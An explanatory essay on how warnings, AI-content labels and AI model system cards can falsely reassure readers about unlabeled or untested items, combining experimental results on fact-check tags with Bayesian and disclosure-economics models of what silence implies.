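# When partial safety labels make unlabeled things look safe

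## What partial safety labels are, and what a missing label can mean

A partial safety label is a warning, test result or risk report that covers only some of the things readers might expect it to cover. For example, social media platforms attach warnings to some false news stories and some AI-made pictures, and AI developers publish test results for some of the dangers their models might pose. Besides informing people about the labeled items, such labels can change what people believe about the unlabeled ones.

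Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this in April 2025 with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each participant saw twelve posts in Instagram's format. Six contained real news photographs, and six contained pictures made or altered with AI, including one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring, which never happened. One group of participants saw no labels. Two other groups saw labels on three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random. The label read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. The remaining three AI pictures had no label, like the real photographs. For every post, participants were asked whether the event in the image had actually taken place.

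Labels lowered belief in the labeled pictures by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Belief in the unlabeled posts rose by about 0.019, a fifth as much. Most of the evidence for that rise comes from the real photographs. For the unlabeled AI-made pictures alone, the estimated rise was 0.011, too small for a study of this size to distinguish from zero.

Pawelczyk and colleagues describe an implied authenticity effect, in which people judge unlabeled media more likely to be real or human-made when other media carry AI labels. Wittenberg and colleagues, who studied labels on AI-made images, had already suggested in 2025 that this might happen. The idea goes back to the implied truth effect, in which people believe unlabeled items more because other items carry warnings. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found this with fact-check warnings on news headlines.

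To test whether labels on some posts change how much people believe the unlabeled ones, researchers randomly assign people to a feed with some labels or to the same feed with none, then compare belief in the unlabeled posts across the two groups. Those posts are identical in both feeds, so a difference beyond chance must come from the labels on their neighbors. Comparing labeled and unlabeled posts within one feed can't isolate this effect, because people would believe the labeled posts less even if they concluded nothing from a missing label. That drop in belief, measured against the same post shown without labels, is the warning effect.

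Even so, the result is the net of two opposing effects. Alongside the implied truth effect, labels may have a general scepticism effect, reminding people that some of what they see is false and so lowering belief in everything, labeled or not. If a study finds no change in belief in unlabeled items, the two effects may have cancelled each other out.

### Three kinds of disclosure

The experiments deal with content labels, each of which marks a single headline, image, video or text. Platforms attach many of these themselves. After the 2016 US election, for example, Facebook began to tag stories that outside fact-checkers had disputed. The law now requires some others. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required clear labels on deepfakes and certain AI-generated text, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated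 content* (2026). Deployers, which are organizations that use AI technology supplied by other companies, are responsible for the labeling. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* explains that the accompanying code has them use an icon designed by the Commission, or an equivalent. Software can also attach a label that people do not see. *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026), from the industry standards body C2PA, describes tamper-evident metadata that records that AI made or modified a file and can mark the altered region of an image or recording. In all these schemes, an item without a label is one that nobody flagged.

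Most partial safety labeling schemes are warning-only, meaning they mark items that fail a check and leave both passed and unchecked items blank. Two-sided labeling also marks items that pass, so a blank means "not checked".

A model card is a developer's published document on a model's uses, tests and risks. Longer ones are usually called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, is more than two hundred pages long and reports evaluations in seven areas, from cybersecurity to the model's own welfare. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. A card therefore covers the tests that a developer ran or commissioned and decided to report. It has no results for risks that nobody built a test for, or for tests that the developer skipped. Anthropic warns in general terms that, for models that do not push the frontier,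 it may skip laborious methods such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

Threshold reports are narrower. In them, a developer states, with evidence, whether a model has reached a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. These reports are sometimes separate documents and sometimes chapters of a system card, so the same PDF can be both a model card and a threshold report. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which means that it could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic does not treat the model as having "CB-2" capabilities, which would let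 it stand in for the scarce experts needed for novel weapons.

Other developers set different thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses three tracked categories, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the "High" level for self-improvement while GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below it, and that OpenAI rated both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. A threshold report gives no label for dangers for which the developer has set no threshold. Nor does "below High" alone show how close a model is to the threshold, since it applies both to a model with barely any of the ability and to one that almost qualifies.

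A verdict can also be a precaution rather than a measurement. Anthropic writes of Mythos 5.1 that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold, and that it has "conservatively" treated earlier models as if they did. For CB-2, it concludes that the model does not cross the threshold, citing weaknesses such as poor strategic judgment and few novel ideas. A reader who sees only "CB-1: yes, CB-2: no" would not know that the "yes" is a precaution, while the "no" is a judgment about evidence.

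### What a blank can mean

An item without a mark looks the same in all of the following cases.

- Somebody checked it and it passed. People who read a blank this way have reason to believe the item more, and Pennycook and colleagues take this reading to be the source of the implied truth effect.
- Nobody checked it. Pennycook and colleagues expect this to be the fate of most false news, because inventing a story takes far less work than assessing one.
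- Nobody could check it, or the check settled nothing. Both visible and invisible AI marks can be removed, mimicked or degraded, a point that Reed Smith's *AI transparency in the UK and EU* passes on, so a picture with no mark may be a photograph or may be an AI image that has lost its mark. Tests of models can fail in a similar way. A variant of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, because the test appeared to have hit its ceiling and the people whom the model had to influence were simulated.
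- Somebody checked it and has not published the result. Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked Facebook email of 2017, according to which the company took more than three days to tag an article after fact-checkers had disputed it. For those three days the blank sat on a story that had already failed. Developers also withhold material on purpose. Anthropic, in a risk report on its model Mythos Preview, gives two reasons for redacting text: the risk of helping people misuse the model, and commercial sensitivity. Outsiders sometimes see more than the public does. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluation group had a version of another Anthropic risk report with five passages that the public version lacks.
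- The item falls outside the question. Under the EU rules, AI-generated text on matters of public interest needs no label if it has gone through human review and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it, as the European Commission explains. An unlabeled article may therefore be AI-written and fully compliant.

People do not reliably tell these cases apart, even when the labels are explained to them. In one of the headline experiments, participants were told that unchecked headlines and headlines found to be true would both appear without a stamp. Afterwards, 38.3 percent of those who had seen only "FALSE" stamps said that the unstamped headlines had been checked and verified. Among those who had also seen "TRUE" stamps on some headlines, 16.0 percent said so.

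### Coverage and scope

An item can go unlabeled for two different reasons. One is a gap in coverage, which is the share of the items a label is meant to apply to that somebody has checked and labeled. In the German feed, three of the six AI-made pictures were labeled, so coverage was half. Checking more items narrows this gap. How much checking is enough depends on the balance between the warning effect and the implied truth effect. Break-even coverage is the share of false items that must carry a label before average belief in false items falls.

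The scope of a label or test is the question it addresses. Pennycook and colleagues give the example of hyperpartisan stories, which report real events in a heavily biased and misleading way. A fact-checker could read every one of these stories and have no grounds to label any of them "FALSE", and readers might well trust them more because they have no label. Only a different label, such as one about bias, would help.

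The label in the German study didn't match the question participants had to answer. "AI-generated" describes how a picture was made, whereas participants judged whether an event took place, and an AI-made picture may illustrate something that did happen. One of the six AI-made pictures showed an altered protest sign, which someone could have made with ordinary photo editing. Pawelczyk and colleagues concede that "AI-generated" might itself mislead for that picture and that "Misleading" could be the better label.

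The same distinction applies to documents about models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the company's models as of July 15. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* observes that this was before the release of Claude Opus 5, so the report does not cover that model. Anthropic addresses such gaps by discussing in each new system card how the new model changes the assessment in the latest risk report. The post also points out that the report covers only three threats (misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons) and leaves out others, such as the loss of jobs to AI. Further system cards written to the same plan would not fill that gap in scope.

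### Opposite meanings of the same silence

Under warning-only labeling, a checker marks an item only after finding a fault. Good items are left blank, so a blank is some evidence that an item is good, and the evidence is stronger when more checking was done. In a document that lists good results, a missing entry counts against the model instead. A developer that tested for a danger and found the model safe would have every reason to publish the result, so its absence suggests that nobody ran the test or that the outcome was unwelcome. Actual model cards fall between the two, because developers also publish bad results. For example, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than the earlier Opus 5 in an audit of misaligned behavior. But a missing result in such a card never means that the model passed.

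The typical mistakes differ accordingly. A person scrolling through a feed may take a missing label as a sign that a post is safe, as if someone had examined every post. The reader of a long document may judge the model by the tests on the page without allowing for those that are missing, which consumer psychologists call omission neglect. Either mistake can lead to false reassurance, meaning more confidence in an unlabeled or untested thing than the checks justify.

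Some added confidence is justified, though. Half of the twelve posts in the German study were real photographs. Labels marked three of the AI-made pictures, which left nine unlabeled posts, six of them real. Someone who knew these numbers would be right to raise the chance that an unlabeled post was real from one in two to two in three. Any confidence above that is false reassurance, and someone who assumed the labels had caught every AI-made picture would be certain that every unlabeled post was real.

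The experiments by Pennycook and colleagues and by Pawelczyk and colleagues tested only labels on content. Whether model cards and threshold reports falsely reassure their readers needs separate evidence, and there are reasons to expect a different answer. An experimenter can show people an unlabeled picture and ask them about it directly, but an untested danger usually has no line in the document, so a reader may never form a belief about it that a study could measure. Readers also differ, since a regulator or an engineer who works through a system card may know which tests to look for and a journalist who reads only its summary may not.

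## Why a missing label can raise or lower confidence

A missing label raises confidence that an item is safe when labels mark unsafe items, and lowers it when labels mark safe ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the change.

### Warnings on items that fail

Pennycook and colleagues supplement their experiments on headlines with a mathematical model of a reader who follows Bayes' rule. The reader starts with estimates of how likely a headline is to be true (p), how likely fact-checkers are to have examined it (c), and how likely they are to misjudge what they examine.

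Suppose for now that checkers never misjudge anything. A true headline then stays blank whether or not anyone examines it. A false one stays blank only if nobody does, which has a probability of 1 − c. So true blanks make up a share p of all headlines, false blanks make up a share (1 − p)(1 − c), and the probability that a blank headline is true is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

If half of 100 headlines are true and c is 0.4, checkers mark 20 of the 50 false ones. Of the 80 unmarked headlines, 50 are true, so belief that an unmarked headline is true should rise from 0.5 to 0.625. If c is 0.05, checkers mark two or three false headlines, and belief should rise only to 0.513. For the German Instagram study, where c is 0.5, the formula gives two in three, the same as counting the posts.

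A reader who follows Bayes' rule can't avoid this rise. Belief in the 20 marked headlines falls from 0.5 to 0, and belief in the 80 blank ones rises to 0.625. The average over all 100 stays at 0.5 because half of the headlines are still true, so warnings that lower belief in some headlines have to raise it in the others. Pennycook and colleagues find both a warning effect and an implied truth effect whatever the reader's starting beliefs. The rise is small, though, when the reader was already nearly sure. With p at 0.9 and c at 0.4, belief in a blank headline goes up by less than 0.04.

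Checkers who make mistakes weaken the inference. Let a be the chance that they wrongly mark a true headline that they examine, and b the chance that they let a false one pass. A true headline now stays blank with probability 1 − ca and a false one with probability 1 − c(1 − b), so belief in a blank becomes

p(1 − ca) / (p(1 − ca) + (1 − p)(1 − c(1 − b))).

If p is 0.5, c is 0.4, and checkers wrongly mark 10% of the true headlines they check and miss 10% of the false ones, belief in an unmarked headline should be 0.6 instead of 0.625. Readers should also keep some belief in a marked headline, in this case 0.1. A blank still raises belief as long as checkers mark false headlines more often than true ones. If they marked both equally often, neither labels nor blanks would carry any information.

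All of this holds p fixed, but warnings may change p too. A reader who sees several of them may conclude that false headlines are more common than they had thought, which is one way to understand the general scepticism effect. If the warnings lower p from 0.5 to 0.375 and c is 0.4, a missing warning raises belief back to 0.5, so the two effects cancel out.

### When readers assume too much checking

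David Rand, one of the researchers behind the headline experiments, told MIT News that the implied truth effect "is actually perfectly rational", because an untagged story may be one that checkers verified. He is right that a missing tag should raise confidence, but the size of the increase should depend on c, which someone scrolling through a feed can seldom know. A reader who assumes that checkers examine 40 percent of headlines will give an untagged one a 0.625 probability of being true. If checkers actually examine 5 percent, the probability should be only 0.513, so the reader's confidence is too high by 0.11.

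The same mistake determines whether warnings do more harm than good. When readers know the true coverage, their average belief in false headlines always falls. With c at 0.4, belief in 20 of the 50 false headlines drops to 0 and belief in the other 30 rises to 0.625, for an average of 0.375. But if readers assume 40 percent coverage when the true figure is 5 percent, belief in the unlabeled 95 percent of false headlines rises to 0.625. The average is then 0.594, which is higher than the 0.5 it would be with no labels at all.

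In this model, with error-free checkers, break-even coverage equals the coverage that readers assume multiplied by 1 − p, which here is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. Warnings can therefore help even when readers overestimate coverage. When half of all headlines are true, warnings raise average belief in the false ones only if readers assume more than twice the actual coverage. This fits a remark by Pennycook and colleagues that the implied truth effect may be smaller if people believe that most headlines go unchecked. It also means that a platform can cause net harm without changing its labels, by giving the impression that it checks more headlines than it does.

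### Marking the passes as well

Pennycook and colleagues show that the implied truth effect disappears from their model under two-sided labeling. The result depends on an assumption, which becomes visible if the chance of checking can differ between true headlines (v) and false ones (w). Belief in a blank is now

p(1 − v) / (p(1 − v) + (1 − p)(1 − w)).

When v and w are equal, they cancel and belief stays at p. A missing label then gives no information about whether a headline is true, because true and false headlines are equally likely to go unexamined. The researchers' test of two-sided labels met this condition by design, since they labeled a random three-quarters of the true headlines and a random three-quarters of the false ones.

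Fact-checkers outside a laboratory have good reason to start with stories that look suspicious. Suppose they check 60 percent of false headlines and 20 percent of true ones, and label each one they check as true or false. Out of 100 headlines, half of them true, 40 true and 20 false ones stay unlabeled, so a reader should put the probability that an unlabeled headline is true at 0.667. If the same checkers labeled only the false headlines, the probability would be 0.714, so labeling the true ones as well removes less than a quarter of the rise from 0.5. The remaining rise is justified because the checkers have labeled more of the false headlines than the true ones, which leaves the unlabeled group more accurate than average.

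The bias could also run the other way if a platform began by verifying well-known publishers, whose stories are mostly true. If it checked 60 percent of true headlines and 20 percent of false ones, a reader's confidence that an unlabeled headline is true should fall to 0.333. Under two-sided labeling, readers therefore need to know how the checkers chose which headlines to check in order to interpret a missing label correctly, even if the meaning of each label is clear.

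### An issuer that publishes only passes

Suppose whoever runs a safety test also decides whether to publish the result, and publishes only passes. Of 100 AI models, half are safe with respect to some danger. Developers test each model with a probability of 0.8, and the test makes no errors. Forty safe models get a published pass. The other sixty have no published result, because ten safe and ten unsafe models were never tested and forty unsafe models failed. Only ten of those sixty are safe, so a reader who finds no result for a model should lower their belief that it is safe from 0.5 to 0.167.

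In general, if s is the prior probability of safety and t the probability of testing, belief after silence is

s(1 − t) / (s(1 − t) + (1 − s)).

This formula mirrors the warning-only one. The table gives the belief a reader who starts at 0.5 should hold about an unmarked item. In the two-sided column, good and bad items are equally likely to be checked.

| Chance that someone checks or tests | Only failures marked | Both marked | Only passes published |
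|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.513 | 0.500 | 0.487 |
| 0.4 | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 0.8 | 0.833 | 0.500 | 0.167 |

When hardly anyone tests, a missing label is weak evidence under any of these policies. The columns diverge as testing increases. Readers are therefore falsely reassured if they assume too little testing under passes-only disclosure, or too much under warnings-only disclosure. For example, under passes-only disclosure, a reader who thinks developers test 5 percent of the time when they actually test 80 percent of the time will put the probability of safety at 0.487, when only 0.167 is justified. That error of 0.32 is almost three times the error in the headline example.

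Selective publication also makes a published pass weaker evidence of safety. Suppose an unsafe model has a one-in-ten chance of passing a test. If the developer can run five independent versions of the test and publish whichever one the model passes, the chance of at least one pass is 41 percent. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economic literature, describes a similar result for credit ratings. Even if each agency's rating is unbiased, the published ratings are biased if companies can shop around and choose which ratings to disclose.

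Developers of AI models publish some bad results, so the passes-only case is an extreme. If a developer with a testing rate of 0.8 publishes all its passes and half of its failures, a missing result should leave belief that the model is safe at 0.25. If it publishes every failure too, belief returns to 0.5. Belief could rise above 0.5 if the developer tests mainly where it expects trouble, by the same arithmetic as with fact-checkers who pick suspicious stories. Anthropic's policy of sometimes skipping laborious trials for models that do not push the frontier might be a case of this. But a missing result should reassure readers only if they have some assurance that the developer tests most where the danger is greatest and that it would have published a failure.

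### The argument that silence should disappear

When buyers assume that a missing label means failure, a seller with a mediocre result might do better to publish it than to stay silent. Economists developed this idea into an argument that sellers will disclose everything even when no law requires it.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses boxes of apples to explain why a missing label can lower confidence. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are in it. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, the buyer should conclude there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. If there is no label, the buyer should conclude the box is empty.

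The process is called "unraveling" because it can be pictured in stages. Suppose every number of apples is equally likely and buyers begin by assuming that an unlabeled box holds the average number, 50. Every seller with more than 50 then gains by adding a label. Once they all do, the unlabeled boxes hold between 0 and 50 apples, 25 on average, so sellers with more than 25 add labels too. This continues until only the empty boxes are unlabeled. Grossman stresses that competition is not necessary, because a monopolist's customers can reason the same way about a single box.

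Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a more general version. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can reveal or withhold each one, but can't falsify any. He earns more when the customer buys more. He can always reveal everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the customer with a lower opinion of the product than the full truth would. But a customer who understands his strategy can't have too high an opinion on average, for the same reason that beliefs about marked and blank headlines have to balance. If the customer's opinion is never too low and is not too high on average, it must be right every time. The customer reaches this opinion by assuming that any fact the salesman withholds is very unfavorable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism."

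This is the case where t equals 1 in the formula for silence. Every issuer knows its own result, and belief after silence drops to zero. In the earlier example, the ten untested safe models keep that belief at 0.167. Their developers have nothing to publish, and developers whose models failed can hide among them. Dye (1985) analyzed this possibility in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, while studying why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts. If some silent parties really don't know their results, disclosure stays incomplete even when everyone reasons perfectly.

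Milgrom says his result depends on the customer being able to verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." That condition is hard to meet for tests of AI models. An outsider can sometimes repeat a test that a developer reports, but confirming that the developer ran no other tests is much harder.

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind unraveling. They include that sellers are informed, can disclose for free, and do not respond strategically to one another; that quality runs along a single dimension; and that buyers all want the same thing, will pay for any improvement in it, know the range of quality on the market, and draw the right conclusion about products whose sellers keep quiet. Real markets violate most of these assumptions. When disclosure costs money, only sellers above some level of quality find it worthwhile, so buyers should take silence to mean that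 quality is below that level, not that it is the worst possible. Dranove and Jin give the example of highly ranked hospitals, which advertise their rankings while average ones say nothing.

*Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when products have many features and buyers differ in which ones they care about, firms with good products and firms with bad ones may both prefer to stay silent, even if disclosure is free. Knowing more about the products can make customers more responsive to price, which increases price competition. A firm's silence in such a market is therefore weak evidence that its product is bad.

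Unraveling also fails if buyers are naive and don't treat missing information as a bad sign. Patients may believe their own hospital is above average even though it has published nothing, and in that case a hospital with poor results has no reason to publish them. Experiments can measure how much less people think of a seller that discloses nothing.

A law that requires disclosure can reduce testing. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that must publish everything it learns about side effects and so decides to study fewer of them. In the terms used here, the law replaces passes-only publication with full publication and also lowers t. Readers no longer have to worry about hidden failures, but more dangers go untested.

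Milgrom also considers a customer who can take in only a few facts, which is closer to the position of someone reading a 200-page system card. The salesman then shows his best results, as many as the customer can absorb, and the customer should assume that every result left out is no better than the worst one shown. Suppose a product has ten independent test scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and the salesman shows the three best, which are 95, 90 and 80. The other seven must lie between 0 and 80, so the customer should expect them to average 40. Someone who had seen no scores would expect an average of 50, so seeing the three high scores should lower the customer's estimate of each missing one.

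### How a list of passes might reassure anyway

A published pass gives a Bayesian reader reason to be more confident about the danger tested. If the developer would have kept a failure quiet, the same reader should become less confident about a danger the model card leaves out, or at best no more confident than before. Warnings on headlines differ because readers may infer that a false headline would have carried one. If people who read a card full of passed tests become more trusting about untested dangers, their trust must have some cause other than the belief that a bad result would have brought a warning.

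One possible explanation is omission neglect. Suppose a model could be dangerous in five independent ways, and a reader starts out 90% confident that it is safe in each. The developer then publishes passing results for three of them, from tests that make no errors. A reader who forgets the other two will regard the model as safe. A reader who remembers them but infers nothing from the silence will put the chance that the model is safe in all five ways at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If the developer tests for each danger with a probability of 0.8 and hides failures, the correct figure is only 0.41. The forgetful reader is overconfident because they left two dangers out of the calculation, without inferring anything from the missing results.

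*Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003) proposes that this happens because people who do not know a subject well have no ready list of what matters, so they take their criteria from the description they are given. In one experiment, 171 students read comments on four attributes of a bicycle and then wrote down the attributes that matter most in any bicycle. On average, they named 2.25 of the four they had read about and 1.23 of another four shown to other participants.

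In a further experiment, 98 business students read favorable statements about three attributes of a car. Some then divided 100 percentage points of importance among those three attributes and "all other attributes". The rest used a longer list that also named six attributes missing from the description. The three described attributes received 80.8 percent of the weight on the short list and 34.7 percent on the long one. Students with the short list also liked the car more, rating it 1.65 on a scale from −4 to +4, compared with 0.31 for students with the long list.

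Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found much the same in *Fault Trees* (1978), an older study that asked people how often various problems stop a car from starting. When the researchers removed three of the six named problems, participants should have moved the missing share to "all other problems", but they assigned much of it to the problems still on the list. Evidently, seeing a catch-all category was not enough to remind them of what it contained.

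Engineers reading safety tests may judge differently from students rating cars, since the experiments by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues suggest that expertise matters. Participants who knew a lot about bicycles gave no significant extra weight to the attributes they had read about, though only 18 participants were in this group. The results are also more about how favorably people judged than how confident they felt. Students given the short list reported slightly more confidence than the others, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

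Noticing a gap may not solve the problem either. Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney (2026) write in *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge* that consumers who notice that information is missing often infer it, and that their own guesses then make them feel more certain. A reader who sees that a card has no test for some danger might infer from the rest of the card that the result would have been good.

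A reader who believes the list is complete, by contrast, does infer something from a missing entry, and the inference has the same form as the one about headlines. In conversation, people normally assume that a speaker mentions what is relevant, and Sanbonmatsu and colleagues allow that this may explain part of their results. A reader of a model card may likewise assume that the developer has listed every danger worth worrying about. Suppose that a danger is as likely to be serious as trivial, and that the reader expects the developer to list 80 percent of serious dangers and no trivial ones. The probability that an unlisted danger is trivial is then 0.833, the same as for a blank headline when checkers examine 80 percent of headlines. The reader treats each entry as a warning that the danger is real, and so finds a missing entry reassuring. Whether that reassurance is justified depends on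 how well the developer surveyed the possible dangers, not on the results of the tests it ran.

Finally, good results in one area may make readers more confident about others, and part of this can be rational. Suppose half of all developers are careful and half are careless. A careful developer's model has a 0.9 chance of being safe from any given danger, and a careless developer's model has a 0.5 chance, so the overall chance is 0.7. If a model passes an error-free test for one danger, its developer is more likely to be careful, and the chance that the model is safe from another danger rises to 0.76. But suppose the developer had a 0.8 chance of testing for that other danger and would have hidden a failure. If it reports no result, the chance falls to 0.38. A reader who counts the pass but overlooks the missing result will be twice as confident as the evidence supports.

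## Experiments with fact-check warnings on some false headlines

In July and August 2017, Pennycook and colleagues showed 24 headlines to 5,271 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Twelve were true stories from mainstream outlets, and the other twelve were fabrications that the fact-checking site Snopes had debunked. All of them looked like Facebook posts, with a picture, an opening sentence and a source.

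A control group saw no tags. The other group saw Facebook's tag, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", on six of the false headlines. Some members of that group saw the tag on one set of six and the rest saw it on the other set, so every false headline was tagged for some participants and untagged for others. Participants rated each headline's accuracy on a four-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1.

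### Effects on belief

The tag lowered belief in the headlines that carried it by 0.032. Belief in untagged headlines rose by 0.011, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.005 to 0.018. This rise is equivalent to one rating in thirty moving up one step, such as from "not very accurate" to "somewhat accurate". It is small, but it is about a third the size of the drop for tagged headlines, and it applied to three times as many headlines.

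The tags raised belief in true headlines and untagged false headlines by about the same amount. Average belief in untagged false headlines was 0.229, compared with 0.220 for false headlines in the control group. For true headlines it was 0.542, compared with 0.530. Someone who believes a true headline a little more is better informed, so the side effect was not entirely harmful. Since the feed held twelve true headlines and only six untagged false ones, the tags added more than twice as much belief in total to the true headlines as to the untagged false ones. In a feed with many more untagged false headlines than true ones, they would add more belief to the false ones.

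The rise did not depend on whether a headline suited the participant's politics. The warnings, however, lowered belief by about 0.043 for headlines that favored the participant's side and by about 0.022 for the others. This contrasts with some earlier findings that corrections can backfire and strengthen a belief that people are attached to.

These figures come from a different analysis than the one the researchers registered before collecting data. They had planned to compare participants' average ratings, but then learned that this method can bias the results. They report that the original analysis leads to the same conclusions.

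Pennycook and colleagues also asked some of the participants who had seen tags what a missing tag meant. Of these, 21.5 percent answered that fact-checkers had verified the untagged headlines, about half said that nobody had checked them yet, and 28.3 percent gave some other answer. If the whole rise in belief came from the 21.5 percent, their belief in untagged headlines must have risen by about 0.05 on average, which is more than the tags lowered belief in tagged headlines.

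### Effects on sharing

In February 2019 the researchers ran a second experiment, this time asking participants whether they would consider sharing each headline on Facebook. The 1,568 participants all had a social media account and were willing to share political content. Each saw 16 true and 16 false headlines. The researchers stamped the word "FALSE" in red across the picture instead of using the discreet "Disputed" tag.

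A control group saw no stamps. A second group saw a "FALSE" stamp on 12 of the 16 false headlines. A third group saw the same stamps and also a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true headlines, which makes the labeling two-sided. The table gives the percentage of headlines that participants would consider sharing.

| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
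| False, stamped | – | 16.1 | 13.7 |
| False, unstamped | 29.8 | 36.2 | 26.9 |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0 |
| True, unstamped | 40.9 | 44.5 | 35.2 |

When only false headlines had stamps, willingness to share rose by 6.4 percentage points for unstamped false headlines and by 3.6 points for true ones. Pennycook and colleagues estimated that the implied truth effect was roughly a third as large as the warning effect, as in the 2017 experiment. In the raw percentages for false headlines alone, though, the 6.4-point rise is almost half the 13.7-point fall for stamped headlines. The researchers also found that leaving a headline unstamped in the "FALSE"-only feed raised sharing by about as much as a "TRUE" stamp did in the feed with both stamps.

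Participants had good reason to think unlabeled headlines were more likely to be true, because the researchers had told them that Snopes had checked 75 percent of the headlines. In the "FALSE"-only feed, that would mean twelve false headlines with a stamp and twelve true ones that were checked but left unlabeled. The eight unchecked headlines, four of them false, were unlabeled too. So 16 of the 20 unlabeled headlines were true, compared with half of the whole set. The inference was sound for the unlabeled headlines as a group, but it also made the four unchecked false ones more believable.

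The survey at the end asked participants whether unstamped headlines were "unchecked", "checked and verified", or "something else", with space to explain. In the "FALSE"-only group, 38.3 percent took them to be verified. Only 6.3 percent wrote the correct answer, that a blank could mean either. Many of the 38.3 percent may have picked the likelier of the two ready-made answers, since by the researchers' instructions twelve of the 20 unstamped headlines would have been verified. The 16.0 percent who said "verified" in the two-sided group, by contrast, were plainly wrong.

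Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the implied truth effect and also pushed willingness to share unstamped headlines below the control group's level, by 2.9 points for false headlines and 5.7 points for true ones. The Bayesian model predicts no change. Perhaps an unstamped headline looks worse beside ones stamped "TRUE", or perhaps people hesitate to share a headline when their friends might notice that nobody has verified it. A platform that adopted two-sided labels might therefore reduce the sharing of accurate stories that its checkers had not reached.

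All the effects were larger than in 2017, but the experiment can't show why because it differed from the earlier work in several ways. The stamps were easier to see, and participants knew what they meant. Participants had also heard that fact-checkers had covered three-quarters of the headlines, which by itself makes a headline without a stamp more reassuring. They answered a different question, and the researchers had excluded people who never share political content.

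### Studies that found no spillover

Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, looked for the same effect and did not find it. They ran their experiment in May 2017 with 2,994 people from Mechanical Turk. Apart from a comparison group that saw no headlines, each participant rated three true headlines and six false ones, half of them favorable to Donald Trump and half hostile. Some groups saw a tag on four of the six false headlines that read either "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" or "Rated false by Snopes.com and PolitiFact".

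On a scale from 1 to 4, the "Disputed" tag lowered belief in tagged headlines by 0.24, and the "Rated false" tag lowered it by 0.34. Belief in the untagged false headlines rose by 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, but neither rise was statistically significant. The researchers excluded headlines that participants saw before their first tag, since a tag can't affect a rating already given.

In March 2021, Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025, *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*) showed nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false, to 1,000 people in each of Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. One group saw four of the six false posts each debunked by a short comment from another user. A second group saw the same comments with a link to a news organization's fact-check, and a control group saw no comments. Neither kind of comment significantly changed belief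 in the uncorrected posts, true or false.

To compare these results with the 2017 experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, we put them all on one scale. Both later studies used four-point ratings, which span three points from lowest to highest, so we multiply the 0-to-1 figures by three. The rise of 0.011 becomes 0.034. The next table shows the effects on belief in these units. For Altay and colleagues, the changes in corrected posts are the range across the three countries, and the confidence intervals are approximate, calculated from the published p-values.

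| Study and label | False items labeled | Change in labeled items | Change in unlabeled false items | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, 2017 experiment, "Disputed" | 6 of 12 | −0.10 | +0.03 (true and false together) | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Clayton and colleagues, "Disputed" | 4 of 6 | −0.24 | +0.02 | −0.07 to 0.11 |
| Clayton and colleagues, "Rated false" | 4 of 6 | −0.34 | +0.04 | −0.05 to 0.16 |
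| Altay and colleagues, comment | 4 of 6 | −0.01 to −0.08 | +0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Altay and colleagues, comment with link | 4 of 6 | −0.07 to −0.16 | −0.06 | −0.14 to 0.02 |

Three of the four later estimates are close to 0.03. Their intervals include zero because the samples were too small, a limitation that Clayton and colleagues acknowledge. If the true effect were 0.034, a study as precise as Clayton and colleagues' or Altay and colleagues' would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in seven. A rough precision-weighted average of all five estimates is still 0.03, mainly because the 2017 experiment by Pennycook and colleagues carries about four-fifths of the weight. So the evidence that tags slightly raise belief in untagged headlines comes largely from one big experiment, which the smaller ones do little to confirm or refute.

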